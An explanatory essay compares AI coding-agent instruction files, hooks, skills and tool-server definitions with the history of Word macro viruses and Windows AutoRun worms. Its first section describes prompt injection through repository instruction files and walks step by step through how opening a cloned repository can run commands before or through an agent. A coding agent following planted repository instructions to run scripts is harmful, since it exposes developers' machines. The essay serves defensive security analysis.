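# What document macro defenses teach about agent instruction files in repositories

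## How documents, USB drives and repositories come to carry instructions

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's behalf. Many repositories now contain files written for these agents. Some give guidance in plain language, which the model reads at the start of a session. Others contain commands that the agent's software runs automatically. A developer who copies a stranger's repository gets these files along with the code, so the stranger gains some influence over what happens on the developer's machine.

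Word documents and USB drives posed much the same problem decades earlier. A macro is a small program inside a document, run by the application that opens the document. Offices use macros to fill in forms or tidy up spreadsheets. Some run only when the user clicks something, but others run as soon as the document opens, which let the Melissa virus spread by email in 1999. Windows had a similar feature for discs and drives, called AutoRun. When a user inserted one, Windows read a text file named autorun.inf in its top folder and launched the program named there, or offered to. Software publishers liked AutoRun because it could open an installer as soon as the customer inserted a CD. The Conficker worm later used it to spread on USB sticks.

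Microsoft introduced AutoRun with Windows 95 and stopped most automatic execution from USB drives in 2011. It began blocking macros from the internet by default only in 2022. Coding agents gained comparable instruction files within a couple of years, and in 2026 the Miasma worm spread through them.

### The new files and what sets them off

An instruction file is a plain-language file in a repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads as guidance. Typical lines give the test command, the indentation style or the folder where a certain kind of code belongs. Agents usually load the file at the start of a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and every folder above it at launch. It loads one from a subfolder only when the model reads or edits another file there, so an instruction file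 deep in a large repository can load an hour into a session.

A hook is a command that runs at a set point in an agent's session, such as when the session starts, when the user submits a prompt, or just before the agent uses a tool. Anthropic's examples include a script that blocks destructive shell commands and one that checks code style after each edit. Because hooks are often security controls, banning them all would remove some protections.

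A tool-server definition connects the agent to an outside program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024 that spares developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and tool. The definition of a remote server may be just a web address. A local server is a process that the agent starts on the developer's own machine, and opening the project can be enough to start it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). Code editors have a similar, older feature called a task, which is a command for building or testing a project. An editor can start some tasks when a person opens the folder. Hooks, editor tasks and tool-server definitions are all executable settings, meaning repository files that name a command which a tool runs automatically.

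A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when the model judges that it fits the user's request. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to Anthropic in October 2025 and reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

### What depends on the model and what does not

Ordinary software runs the command in an executable setting whenever the specified event occurs. The model has no say in this, so an attacker who controls the command doesn't need to persuade it. An instruction file has no effect unless a model reads and follows it, which is less certain. Anthropic says that Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", follows long files less reliably, and may follow either of two conflicting rules. For actions that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks "rather than relying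 on the LLM to choose to run them".

Macros and AutoRun both make a computer run code. Word ran a macro whatever it contained, and to block one, Microsoft had to make Word refuse to run it. A vendor can guarantee that its own software will refuse to run a program, but nobody can guarantee that a model won't act on a sentence it has already read.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), written for Google, sorts these files differently, into four groups: what executes, what instructs, what connects and what extends (editor extensions). This works well as an inventory for someone searching a disk. But it puts hooks and tool servers under "connects" and editor tasks under "executes", although a tool can start all three without input from the model. For choosing a defense, it seems more useful to sort the files by whether the model can influence what they do.

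Some features depend on the model's cooperation for only part of what they do. A skill's text works only if the model follows it, but a skill in Claude Code can also declare hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session once someone invokes the skill. The plain text that a session-start hook prints goes into the model's context, where it may work as an instruction. An MCP server starts as ordinary software, though its tools run only if the model calls them.

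### Prompt injection, provenance and default deny

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The familiar case is an order to the agent buried in a web page or bug report. A defender can argue that orders to the agent don't belong in a bug report, but can't say the same of an instruction file, which is meant to contain them. Li and colleagues make this point about skills, which consist entirely of instructions and so have no boundary between instruction and data. Datadog Security Labs credits reinforcement learning with helping models recognize malicious intent, but adds that no model will ever be completely resistant. An instruction to run a setup script before the tests could be hostile or normal, and the wording alone may not show which.

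That is why provenance matters, meaning the record of where a file or text came from and who could have changed it. Windows keeps a crude version in the Mark of the Web, a label it attaches to files from the internet or another untrusted zone. Claude Code makes a similar distinction for settings.local.json, a file that normally holds the developer's own preferences. Claude Code normally applies the file's permission rules without asking. If git tracks the file, however, it came with the repository, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code holds back even the same rules until the developer trusts the folder.

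Default deny is a rule that blocks something unless a person or policy has specifically allowed it. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close because it holds any shell command that matches no existing rule until the user approves it. Most sessions no longer begin in Manual mode, however, because Anthropic now starts interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode. In Auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it predicts are unsafe, instead of applying a fixed rule to each command as Manual mode does.

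A trust prompt is a dialog that asks the user whether to trust a document, folder or project before its active content runs. Content-bound approval covers only the exact content the user reviewed, so any change requires a new approval. Software usually detects changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the file.

### Opening one repository, step by step

Suppose a developer finds a small mapping library and wants to fix a bug in it. The repository contains a CLAUDE.md, a session-start hook for Claude Code, and an editor task set to run when the folder opens.

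1. The developer clones the repository. This copies the files to disk, and none of the three does anything yet.
2. The developer opens the folder in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which shows a trust prompt. After a yes, the editor can run the task. No model has taken part, and the same thing could happen to someone who has never installed an agent. Fake recruiters have already used this route against job applicants.
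3. The developer starts Claude Code in the same folder and gets a second trust prompt, this time from the agent. Acceptance covers the whole repository, apart from any other repository nested inside it, and Claude Code remembers it.
4. The session-start event fires and the hook's command runs. If it prints plain text, Claude Code adds that to what the model can see.
5. Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md, as a message that comes after its own built-in instructions. The developer still has not typed a word.
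6. The developer asks for the bug fix. Now the model works with the text of CLAUDE.md in view. If that text includes a request to run some script first, the model may try to run it, and the command goes through whatever permission check is in force.

The model's judgment, or a check on an individual command, could have stopped only the last step, after the task and the hook had finished running. An automated run has even fewer checks, because Claude Code never shows its trust prompt when a script launches it in non-interactive mode.

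Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, arranges the steps differently. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the user must first trust the project and then review each hook's exact definition. Codex stores a hash of that definition and skips the hook if it later changes, which binds the approval to the hook's content. When Datadog Security Labs tested tool servers, they did not get this second review. A local server defined in a trusted project started as soon as the project opened, without a model response or approval of a shell command. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script.

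### Which tool reads which file

Most of the main agents keep instructions and hooks in separate places. The table lists only what a repository can contain, not personal files in the developer's home folder.

| Tool | Instruction files | Where hooks live |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, .claude/rules/, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | .claude/settings.json |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | .codex/hooks.json or .codex/config.toml |
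| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | .gemini/settings.json |
| Cursor | .cursor/rules/ or the older .cursorrules | .cursor/hooks.json |
| GitHub Copilot | .github/copilot-instructions.md, and AGENTS.md in Visual Studio Code | .github/hooks/, .github/copilot/settings.json |

Claude Code reads a project's tool server entries from .mcp.json and shows an approval prompt for them separate from the one for the folder. Codex reads them from .codex/config.toml.

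The session-start trigger is nearly universal. GitHub's *What are hooks?* lists it for Copilot, and Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* lists it for Gemini CLI, a terminal agent. Gemini CLI's project hooks go in the general settings file, as the example in *Writing hooks for Gemini CLI* shows.

The tools have also begun to read each other's files. Microsoft turned on automatic loading of AGENTS.md in Visual Studio Code in September 2025, though it still labeled the feature experimental, according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Copilot also reads hooks from Claude Code's settings files, according to GitHub's hooks reference. This is convenient for a team that uses several agents, but it means that a hook written for one tool can reach another with very different approval rules. Gemini CLI, for example, can list a folder's hooks, skills and tool servers in a trust prompt and ignore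 the project's settings until the user accepts, but the whole feature is off by default, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*.

### How common instruction files are, and what they contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best starting count. A search for the official file names of three tools found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 of 8,370 repositories (23%): 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for Copilot. The repositories all had at least five stars on GitHub and came from a dataset of projects to which coding agents already contribute, so the percentage is a poor guide to GitHub as a whole. It also predates much of the tools' growth in 2026.

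The newer figures for skills are much larger. Li and colleagues put the number of packages in community marketplaces at hundreds of thousands in 2026, and the major marketplaces require no security review before publication. Many of these packages, though, may never have been added to a working repository.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found build and run commands in 62.3% of the instruction files whose contents they analyzed, and security requirements in 14.5%. A command in an instruction file is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack, and a filter that flagged every command would flag most legitimate files. Human review is also difficult, because the median Claude Code file is 485 words long and scores 16.6 on a standard readability scale, in the range of dense technical or legal prose.

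The files also change often. The researchers counted 5,655 commits (saved changes) to Claude Code's instruction files, or about six per file, mostly small additions. Codex files averaged four and Copilot files a little over three. With changes this frequent, content-bound approval would require repeated requests to developers, who may stop reading them.

Numbers like these help in judging which of the defenses that worked against macros and AutoRun depend on conditions that repositories also meet. Blocking internet macros by default relied on a label that stayed with the file on its way to the user's disk, and on most people having little need for macros from strangers. Ending AutoRun for USB drives removed a convenience that users could replace by opening the drive and clicking on a program. A developer who clones an unfamiliar project, however, usually wants its build commands to work and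 may want the agent to know them.

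## Macro viruses and the warnings that followed, 1995 to 2016

In 1995, Word documents could carry macros, which were programs written in Word's own language, WordBasic. Few recipients wanted a stranger's macros, but Word ran any macro named AutoOpen as soon as the document opened, without asking or telling the user. The feature was meant to set up whatever working environment the document needed. That summer, a virus called Concept began using it to spread.

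### How Concept spread

Sarah Gordon, an antivirus researcher, analyzed the Concept virus in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin in 1995. Concept depended on Word's global template, NORMAL.DOT. Word loads this template's macros whenever it starts, and it bases new documents on the template unless the user picks another.

1. The user opens an infected document. Word finds the AutoOpen macro and runs it.
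2. The macro checks whether this copy of Word already has the virus. If not, it copies four macros into the global template. Word had no system of privileges, so a macro that arrived in a document could permanently change how the program worked.
3. One of the four has the same name as Word's Save As command, so Word runs it whenever the user chooses Save As.
4. That macro writes the virus into the document the user is saving, along with a new AutoOpen macro.
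5. The user sends the document to a colleague, who opens it, and the cycle starts again.

Most users saw only a small box containing the number 1, apparently a counter that the virus writer had programmed badly. Concept did no deliberate damage. It contained a macro called PayLoad, but this held only a comment saying that the author had proved the point. Gordon noted that a trivial change would turn it into something worse. Deleting the four macros cured that copy of Word, but the documents it had saved while infected still carried the virus, and opening any of them brought it back.

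Others soon copied the method. CIAC's *CRITICAL Information Concerning Winword Macro Viruses*, a bulletin from the US Energy Department's incident response team, described six macro viruses then in circulation, two of them damaging. Laroux used the method in Excel from 1996, copying itself into a workbook that Excel opened at startup. *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019) lists Laroux, Concept and Melissa among the main viruses of the period.

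### Why people thought documents were safe

Researchers had expected something like this for years. Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, and Harold Highland wrote a security paper about them in 1989. Highland had also built one, and according to Virus Bulletin he told a 1995 conference that he had experimented with it in 1989, realized how far it could spread and locked it away. The antivirus industry was puzzled that macro viruses had not already appeared for the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3.

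Users had been told that reading a document was safe, and it had been. Viruses of the time attached themselves to programs or to the start-up sector of a disk. Form and Parity Boot, which topped Virus Bulletin's list of incidents for July 1995, were both start-up sector viruses. "In the past, you wouldn't get a virus just by reading your e-mail," Gordon said in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. Antivirus programs didn't normally scan Word files. It even seemed that viruses might disappear along with DOS, the older operating system. A November 1996 article in Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2016) counted about ten thousand DOS viruses and fewer than twenty for Windows. But Concept ran inside Word, so the operating system made little difference, and it infected Macs as well as PCs.

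The old advice had been right about documents that held only text. Then Word documents began to hold programs too, with the same .DOC extension, and people kept sharing them. CIAC pointed out that documents move between machines far more than programs do, as different people write and edit them. Microsoft was slow to treat this as a security problem. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn't last!*, recalls that the company insisted on calling Concept a "prank macro". According to O'Reilly, macro viruses at their peak made up 85% of the infections that the Energy Department tracked.

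### Melissa and the familiar sender

Unlike Concept, which spread only when someone shared a file, Melissa mailed itself. CERT/CC, the emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports of it on the afternoon of Friday, March 26, 1999 (CERT/CC, 1999). The virus arrived as a Word document attached to an email. The subject line presented the email as an important message from the sender, identified by full name, and the text presented the attachment as the document the recipient had asked for.

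If the recipient opened the infected document and allowed its macros to run, Melissa first lowered Word's macro security so that later macros would run without a warning. It then used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send copies to the first 50 entries in each address book it could read. If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list got a copy. Finally, it infected the global template, as Concept had done. New documents then carried the virus too, and Melissa could mail out the victim's own files, including confidential ones.

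By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers in over 300 organizations, and one site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, according to a CERT/CC follow-up (1999). The totals come from first-hand reports, so the true number was probably higher. Some organizations had to take their mail systems offline. *Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2015) puts the estimated damage at more than $80 million.

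Melissa spread without exploiting a new flaw in Word. CERT/CC said that the victim had to open the attachment and permit macros, and Word 97 could show a warning first. The usual advice was to beware of unsolicited documents and of software from untrusted sources. But Melissa's emails came from a colleague's real account and looked like replies to a request. A careful person could follow the advice and still enable the macros because they trusted the sender, who hadn't written the macros and usually didn't know that the email existed.

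Some of the 100,000 infections may have happened without the user seeing a warning. Some users may have switched the protection off, and CERT/CC warned that unpatched copies of Word 97 might trust macros in templates, which would let the virus run without a prompt.

### What Microsoft changed between 1997 and 2010

The table shows what happened by default to a macro without a trusted signature when someone opened the document that contained it.

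| Version | Default treatment of the macro | Could the reader turn it on from the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Word 95, as first sold | Ran without a warning | There was no warning |
| Word 97 | Word asked before opening the document | Yes |
| Word 2000 to 2003 | Stayed off | No |
| Office 2007 | Stayed off, with a notice above the document | Yes, through a second dialog |
| Office 2010 and 2013 | Stayed off, with a notice above the document | Yes, with one button |

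The first protection was SCANPROT, a set of defensive macros that users of Word 6.0 could install. Bezroukov's 1997 notes, *Macro Viruses*, recommend it and say that Word 95a and Word 97 had similar protection built in. The Word 97 warning let the user disable the macros, enable them, leave the file closed or read more about the risk. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the warnings from each version of Office and considered this one clear about the danger.

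Word 2000 introduced security levels. Low ran every macro, Medium asked the user whether to run macros, as Word 97 did, and High ran only macros signed by a source the user had chosen to trust. A digital signature identifies who signed a macro and reveals any later change to it. It doesn't show that the macro is harmless, and Dormann warns that attackers may obtain trusted signing keys. Microsoft's *Malformed Word Document Could Enable Macro to Run Automatically* (2001) confirms that Word 2000 and Word 2002 ran only macros signed by a trusted party by default, while Word 97 asked the user.

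That document is a security bulletin about a bug in this check. One part of Word scanned each document for macros and another part ran them. An attacker could edit a file at a low level so that the scanner missed a macro that the other part would still run. The strict default protected users only if the scanner detected every macro that the other part could run. Microsoft issued a patch for the bug.

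Microsoft redesigned its macro warnings in Office 2007, and its *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* explains why. It says most IT departments had been unwilling either to ban macros or to allow them all, so they let users decide. Users couldn't see the document until they answered the prompt, and most enabled the macros to get their work done, whether the file came from a colleague or the internet.

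Microsoft responded in Office 2007 by opening the document immediately with its macros disabled and putting the notice in a Message Bar above the text. Someone who only wanted to read could ignore it. Office 2007 also added trusted locations, folders whose documents run all active content without a prompt. By default these had to be on the user's own disk, and Office did not allow some risky folders to be trusted at all, such as the one where Outlook keeps opened attachments.

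The same release gave documents with macros their own extension, .docm, while ordinary documents now ended in .docx and couldn't hold macros. Mail filters and careful users could use the extension to identify files with macros, though Office still opened the old .doc files, which might or might not contain them. Molyett reports in *Macro intruders sneaking past office* that attackers later exploited the change of formats to hide macros.

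One change in Office 2007 made it less strict by letting users enable unsigned macros. Microsoft says earlier versions disabled these macros and gave users no way to enable them. The overview's table for administrators moving from Office 2003 lists the new default as equivalent to the old Medium level, whereas Word's old default was High.

Office 2010 added Protected View, which opens untrusted files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where macros don't run. The user can read and copy text there but can't edit or print. Protected View was on by default, according to Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010*. To edit the file, the user clicked to leave Protected View, and if the file had macros, the Message Bar then appeared. Office saved both decisions and didn't prompt the user again for that file. Office still disabled all macros by default and notified the user, according to Microsoft's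 *Plan security settings for VBA macros for Office 2010*.

Dormann calls the Office 2010 Message Bar a step backwards. In Office 2007, the bar led to a dialog that explained the risk and kept macros off unless the user changed the selection. The 2010 bar had one obvious button, Enable Content, and no explanation beside it. Users could open an explanation by clicking the words "Macros have been disabled", but Dormann, who was writing an article on the subject, noticed this only when the article was nearly finished.

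### Why macro malware faded

Macro viruses dominated for six years after Concept, until 2001, according to Lemos (2014), in *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language*. They then declined slowly. Szappanos (2014), in *VBA is not dead!*, considered them practically extinct from about 2009. (VBA, or Visual Basic for Applications, is the macro language that replaced WordBasic in Office 97.)

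Most accounts credit Microsoft with the decline of macro malware, but they disagree about what it did and when. *Macro malware on the rise again* (Virus Bulletin, 2014) says that macro malware disappeared once Microsoft disabled macros by default. Szappanos dates that default to Office 2007. Microsoft, quoted in SecurityWeek, credited the "Disable all macros with notification" setting, which is also part of the 2007 design. Office 2007 came too late to explain a decline that started around 2001, and Microsoft's bulletin shows that Word 2000 already kept unsigned macros off. Lagadec's timeline fits better. He dates the block to Office 2000, allows two or three years for a new version of Office to reach most users, and dates the "VBA winter" from 2004 to 2013.

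Even so, the strict default probably doesn't explain the whole decline in macro viruses. If most IT departments really did let users decide, many office workers never had the High setting, yet the viruses declined anyway. Ducklin points to another change that made it harder for macros in a template to copy themselves into clean files. That hindered viruses but not documents that criminals had prepared in advance. Molyett credits greater awareness among users. Attackers could also exploit software flaws instead of using macros. As late as spring 2014, two old Office vulnerabilities each accounted for more of the malicious documents reaching Sophos, the security company where Szappanos worked, than macros did.

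### How macros came back

For attackers, macros were more reliable than software flaws. Dormann explains that an attack on a flaw may work only with a certain version of Office on a certain version of Windows, whereas a macro uses Office as Microsoft designed it. Protected View made flaws harder to exploit but only added a click for macros. The Message Bar was the remaining defense, and attackers discovered that they could ask people to press its button.

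Szappanos dates the first of the new documents to the end of January 2014 and counts at least 75 variants by the summer. Once its macros ran, each one downloaded another malicious program, such as the Zeus banking trojan, rather than copying itself from file to file as earlier macro viruses had. The code was simple, and the attackers put their effort into what the reader saw. One document showed a blurred transaction report and told the reader to enable macros to see it properly, with an arrow pointing to the right place on the screen. Others claimed to be confidential. A few gave no reason to enable macros and seem to have relied on curiosity. *Attackers rely on social engineering to activate* describes a cleverer trick, in which the document presented the yellow warning as a sign that someone had secured the contents.

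Macro malware rose from 6% of the attacks that Sophos detected in June 2014 to 28% in July, according to Paganini's *VBA malware on the rise, a threat wrongly underestimated* (2014). By April 2015, Microsoft was reporting macro downloaders on nearly 501,240 machines, including 125,665 in the United States and 106,387 in the United Kingdom, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Macro malware attacks rise says Microsoft* (2015). The Register's *Macroviruses are BACK and are the future of malware, says Microsoft* (2015) noted that users now practically had to insist on infecting themselves.

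### Whether the warnings failed

The usual lesson is that warnings don't work because people click through them, and many people close to the problem thought so. The admission in the 2007 overview is one example. In *Security Office File Validation Backport for Office 2003 and 2007 User Experience*, the Office team also worried that users clicked through dialog boxes without reading them. Microsoft wrote in 2015, as quoted in CyberCureMe's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*, that users had grown so used to clicking Enable Content that they felt confident judging the risk. Check Point Research wrote in *The death of please enable macros and what it means* that users were fooled "by the tens of thousands".

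None of these gives the share of people who saw the prompt and clicked, and infection counts can't show it because they leave out everyone who closed the document. There is also some evidence on the other side. GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony to Congress about Melissa, says that organizations that trained their staff and warned them of the attack fared much better than those that didn't. The GAO, the US government's audit office, took this from media reports, so the evidence is weak, though it does offer a comparison. The Energy Department thought the risk of damage was low partly because most of its users had no macros in their files and would notice Word's alert. Melissa still spread widely there, but the reasoning is sensible, since a rare warning is easier to take seriously than one that appears every morning on the expenses spreadsheet.

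A prompt can also protect most people and still fail to stop an attack. If a criminal emails a document to 100,000 people and 99% of them leave the macros off, the criminal still gets 1,000 computers. By 2019, according to Lagadec, criminals were sending hundreds of thousands of such emails a day.

The position of the prompt may have mattered as much as its wording. Word 97 showed its prompt before the document opened, so an attacker had to do any persuading in the email. From 2007, users saw the document first, with the button for enabling macros above it, and an attacker could put instructions for using the button in the document itself. Lagadec's timeline points this out. Microsoft had good reason to stop making users answer a security question before they could see a document, but the change let attackers explain the warning to users. A README file in a repository can do the same for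 an editor's trust prompt.

The phrase "disabled by default" describes macros in both Word 2002 and Word 2010, but macros were easier to turn on in Word 2010. In Word 2002, a reader who wanted to run an unsigned macro had to change a security setting first. In Word 2010, the reader only had to press a button, which an attacker could point to in the document's text. Macro malware was declining under the first arrangement and returned under the second. The comparison isn't clean, because the return came about seven years after Office 2007 and attackers had other reasons to switch. Still, it suggests that keeping macros off protects people much better when an attacker can't use the document to persuade them to turn macros on.

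The strict default also disabled legitimate unsigned macros, and Microsoft's account of IT departments choosing a compromise suggests that many departments wouldn't accept this.

### The policy that removed the button, 2016

By March 2016, 98% of the threats against Office that Microsoft's mail protection service detected used macros, though these were detections and not successful infections. On March 22, Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* announced a narrower policy that let administrators block macros only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that came from the internet. Office recognized these files by the Mark of the Web. Files from the organization's own cloud storage were exempt.

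Microsoft illustrated the policy with an invented employee called James, who receives a document by email. It opens in Protected View, and a message at the top persuades him to leave that mode, as the attacker planned. The macros still don't run, because his administrator has blocked them and the document gives him no way to enable them. James sees a notice about the block, becomes suspicious and calls the IT department.

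Dormann recommended going further in a June 2016 article that CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016) urged administrators to read. Dormann argued that in a company of 10,000 people where ten in the finance department need macros, the other 9,990 should have macros disabled without notification. The ten should be able to run only signed macros, and only in Excel. This keeps the useful macros and requires almost nobody to make a decision, but someone has to find out who the ten people are.

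Microsoft extended the policy to Office 2013 that September because customers had asked for this more than anything else, according to Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection*. The policy still had no effect until an administrator turned it on, so home users and small firms without an administrator still had the Enable Content button.

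## AutoRun worms and the end of automatic execution from USB drives, 2008 to 2012

In February 2011, Microsoft stopped Windows XP and Windows Vista from offering to run the program named in a USB drive's autorun.inf file. Worms had been exploiting that offer for years, and within four months of the change, infections by these worms had fallen by more than half. Administrators became able to remove a similar choice from Office, the Enable Content button, five years later.

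### How a worm used autorun.inf

AutoRun overlapped with a second Windows feature called AutoPlay, as Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains. AutoPlay showed a menu of actions for a disc or drive, such as playing its music. It also read autorun.inf, which could add its own entry to the menu.

A worm needed two files on the drive: an autorun.inf to act as the launcher, and the program it named. Brown (2007), in *Memory stick worms*, describes the cycle from the point of view of someone defending an office network. When a user plugged the drive into a clean PC, Windows read the launcher and ran the worm, either at once or when the user double-clicked the drive to open it. The worm copied both files to every disk and shared network drive it could reach, then opened the folder normally so that nothing looked wrong. After that it stayed in memory and copied both files to any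 USB drive that someone plugged in later. Some worms hid the program in a fake recycle bin, which hardly anyone opens on a memory stick. (The Miasma worm of 2026 also relied on small launcher files, this time in repositories.)

Almost any USB device with storage could carry a worm. In *To run or not to run?*, Schouwenberg (2009), who worked for the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, warned that even a brand-new MP3 player, digital picture frame or satnav might have one on it. He also described how Microsoft had tightened AutoRun over several versions of Windows. The table adds later changes. A service pack is a large bundle of updates.

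| Version of Windows | What started a program named in a USB drive's autorun.inf |
|---|---|
| XP, up to Service Pack 1 | Plugging in the drive |
| XP, Service Packs 2 and 3 | Opening the drive in Windows Explorer |
| Vista | Accepting the default option in the AutoPlay dialog |
| Windows 7, and updated copies of XP and Vista from 2011 | Nothing, unless the user found the program and opened it |

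After the changes in Service Pack 2 and Vista, the program was still only one step from running, and people who plugged in a drive would take that step anyway because they meant to open the drive. Schouwenberg didn't expect Vista's dialog to help much either, since running the program was the default choice and the user could tell Windows to do the same every time.

### Conficker's fake folder

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and at first spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. According to *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues, 2012), the worm didn't get far because so many computers already had the patch. A second version, which appeared in late December, could also guess weak administrator passwords and spread through AutoRun. The patch didn't protect against infected USB drives, because AutoRun was working as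 Microsoft had designed it. At its peak, Conficker infected an estimated seven million computers.

On Vista, a user still had to choose the worm's entry in the AutoPlay dialog for it to run. Zdrnja (2009), in *Conficker's autorun and social engineering*, describes how Conficker disguised that entry as the option to open the folder. An autorun.inf file could set both the text and the icon of its entry. Conficker's entry read "Open folder to view files" and had the standard folder icon, which came from one of Windows' own files. The genuine option was further down. A careful user might have noticed that the fake one was under the heading "Install or run program". Conficker's autorun.inf file also contained about 60 kilobytes of random data, which confused some antivirus programs.

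Attackers who used malicious Word documents in 2014 had to persuade readers to click a button that Microsoft had labeled. Tricking users was easier with Conficker because Windows took the button's label from the USB drive, so the worm could disguise the button as an option to open a folder. Clearer wording in the rest of the dialog would not have removed that disguise.

### The off switch that didn't work

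Administrators who wanted to turn AutoRun off had a documented setting in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its configuration. In January 2009, while Conficker was spreading, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned in *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* that the setting did not fully work. Even at its strictest value, which Microsoft said would disable AutoPlay on every type of drive, Windows might still run a program when the user clicked the drive's icon. A second setting could stop Windows from noticing that someone had changed a CD, but newly connected devices could still run code.

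Brown had run into this trouble in 2007. The main setting applied to each user instead of the whole PC, which made it hard to manage in an office. Windows also kept a record of every drive that had been connected, and this record overrode the setting when a drive was reconnected. Brown and a colleague, Emin Atac, worked around both problems by making Windows treat every autorun.inf file as empty. Users then had to find the setup program on a CD themselves, which seems a minor inconvenience. US-CERT recommended the same method in its alert more than a year later.

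Roger, a Microsoft employee, disputed the alert in *Comments on US-CERTs Advisory on Auto-Run*, saying that the company's advice worked once the administrator had installed a separate update. That was true, but Microsoft had sent the update automatically only to Vista and Windows Server 2008. Everyone else had to find and install it by hand until automatic delivery to the other versions began on February 24, according to a Microsoft security advisory (2009). US-CERT tested the update and found it as effective as the workaround when the setting was at its strictest value.

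The update fixed the setting that disables AutoRun but left AutoRun on for USB drives. Administrators could now use the setting to protect their company's computers, but home users who installed every update and didn't know about the registry were still exposed.

### Why the change took until 2011

Schouwenberg asked Microsoft in February 2009 to end AutoRun for programs on writable media, such as USB drives, and keep it for read-only discs. Brief tests of a pre-release version of Windows 7 had shown no improvement over Vista. In April, Microsoft announced nearly the same change for Windows 7. AutoPlay would no longer offer to run programs listed in autorun.inf on USB drives. It would still offer them from CDs and DVDs, with clearer wording to show that the program came from external media. Microsoft's change did not include the exception Schouwenberg had suggested for signed programs on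 writable drives.

Microsoft took much longer to extend this to XP and Vista. It dates the first update for them to August 2009 in some accounts and November in others. Users had to get the update from the company's download site until February 8, 2011, when Microsoft began delivering it through automatic updates.

Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explains why Microsoft waited to turn off AutoRun. The feature had good uses, and Microsoft didn't want to disable it without talking to the companies that relied on it, some of which had concerns. During the wait, some of these partners adopted U3, a technology that makes part of a USB drive look like a CD to Windows, and others documented the change for customers. A Microsoft manager told The Register, in *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, that moving the industry to newer technology had taken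 a lot of work.

Microsoft also had trouble classifying the update. It used the term "security update" for a fix to an accidental flaw, but Shostack wrote of AutoRun that "it's not a bug, it's a feature", so the change went out as an "Important, non-security update". A week later, in the F-Secure security company's post *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Sean (2011) found that XP listed it only as optional, so many computers would not install it automatically. Microsoft changed the delivery on February 22 so that most users with automatic updates wouldn't have to do anything. Customers who preferred the old behavior could download a tool to restore it.

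In hindsight the wait looks too long. Stewart (2011) reports in *Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* that Microsoft's detections of Win32/Autorun, its catch-all name for worms that spread this way, more than doubled during 2010. When the change came, users lost only a little convenience. But Microsoft didn't know in advance how much the update would help. Shostack admitted that nobody could say how many computers had been infected through AutoRun, because the malware that used it usually had other ways to infect them as well.

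### The exemption for CDs and DVDs

The update didn't change AutoRun for CDs and DVDs. Shostack wrote that Microsoft knew someone could write malware for them but hadn't seen any in circulation, and that people burn discs less often than they insert USB drives. Worms also spread by writing their files to whatever the user plugs in, and they can't write to a read-only disc, a point Schouwenberg had relied on.

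The exemption had a gap because Windows relied on each device to report its own type. U3 drives reported themselves as CD drives, and so did some phones. Datamation's *Securing Windows Autorun Autoplay Good Method vs Bad Method* gives the example of the LG Chocolate 3, which did this to make transferring music easier. An attacker who deliberately built such a device could still have used AutoRun on a fully updated PC. This would have been much harder for an ordinary worm, since the part of a U3 drive that appeared as a CD was read-only. The rule was therefore much better at stopping worms than at stopping someone who had prepared a drive for a particular victim.

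A repository is more like a USB drive than a CD in that a worm on a developer's computer can write to any repository the developer can change.

### What the published figures compare

Most of the evidence about the update comes from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that ran on more than 600 million computers a month and removed common malware. Its counts cover only infected computers, whereas counts from antivirus products also include blocked attacks.

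Microsoft published the results in June 2011, and press reports cited different numbers from them. The numbers are consistent because they cover different versions of Windows and start from different dates.

| Published figure | Versions of Windows | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million fewer infections | XP and Vista together | The three months after the update with the three months before |
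| Down 59% | XP | Infections per scanned computer in May 2011 with the 2010 rate |
| Down 74% | Vista | The same |
| Down 68% | All versions | The same |
| Down 62% | XP Service Pack 3 | The infection rate in May 2011 with January 2011 |
| Down 68% | Vista Service Pack 1 | The same |
| Down 82% | Vista Service Pack 2 | The same |

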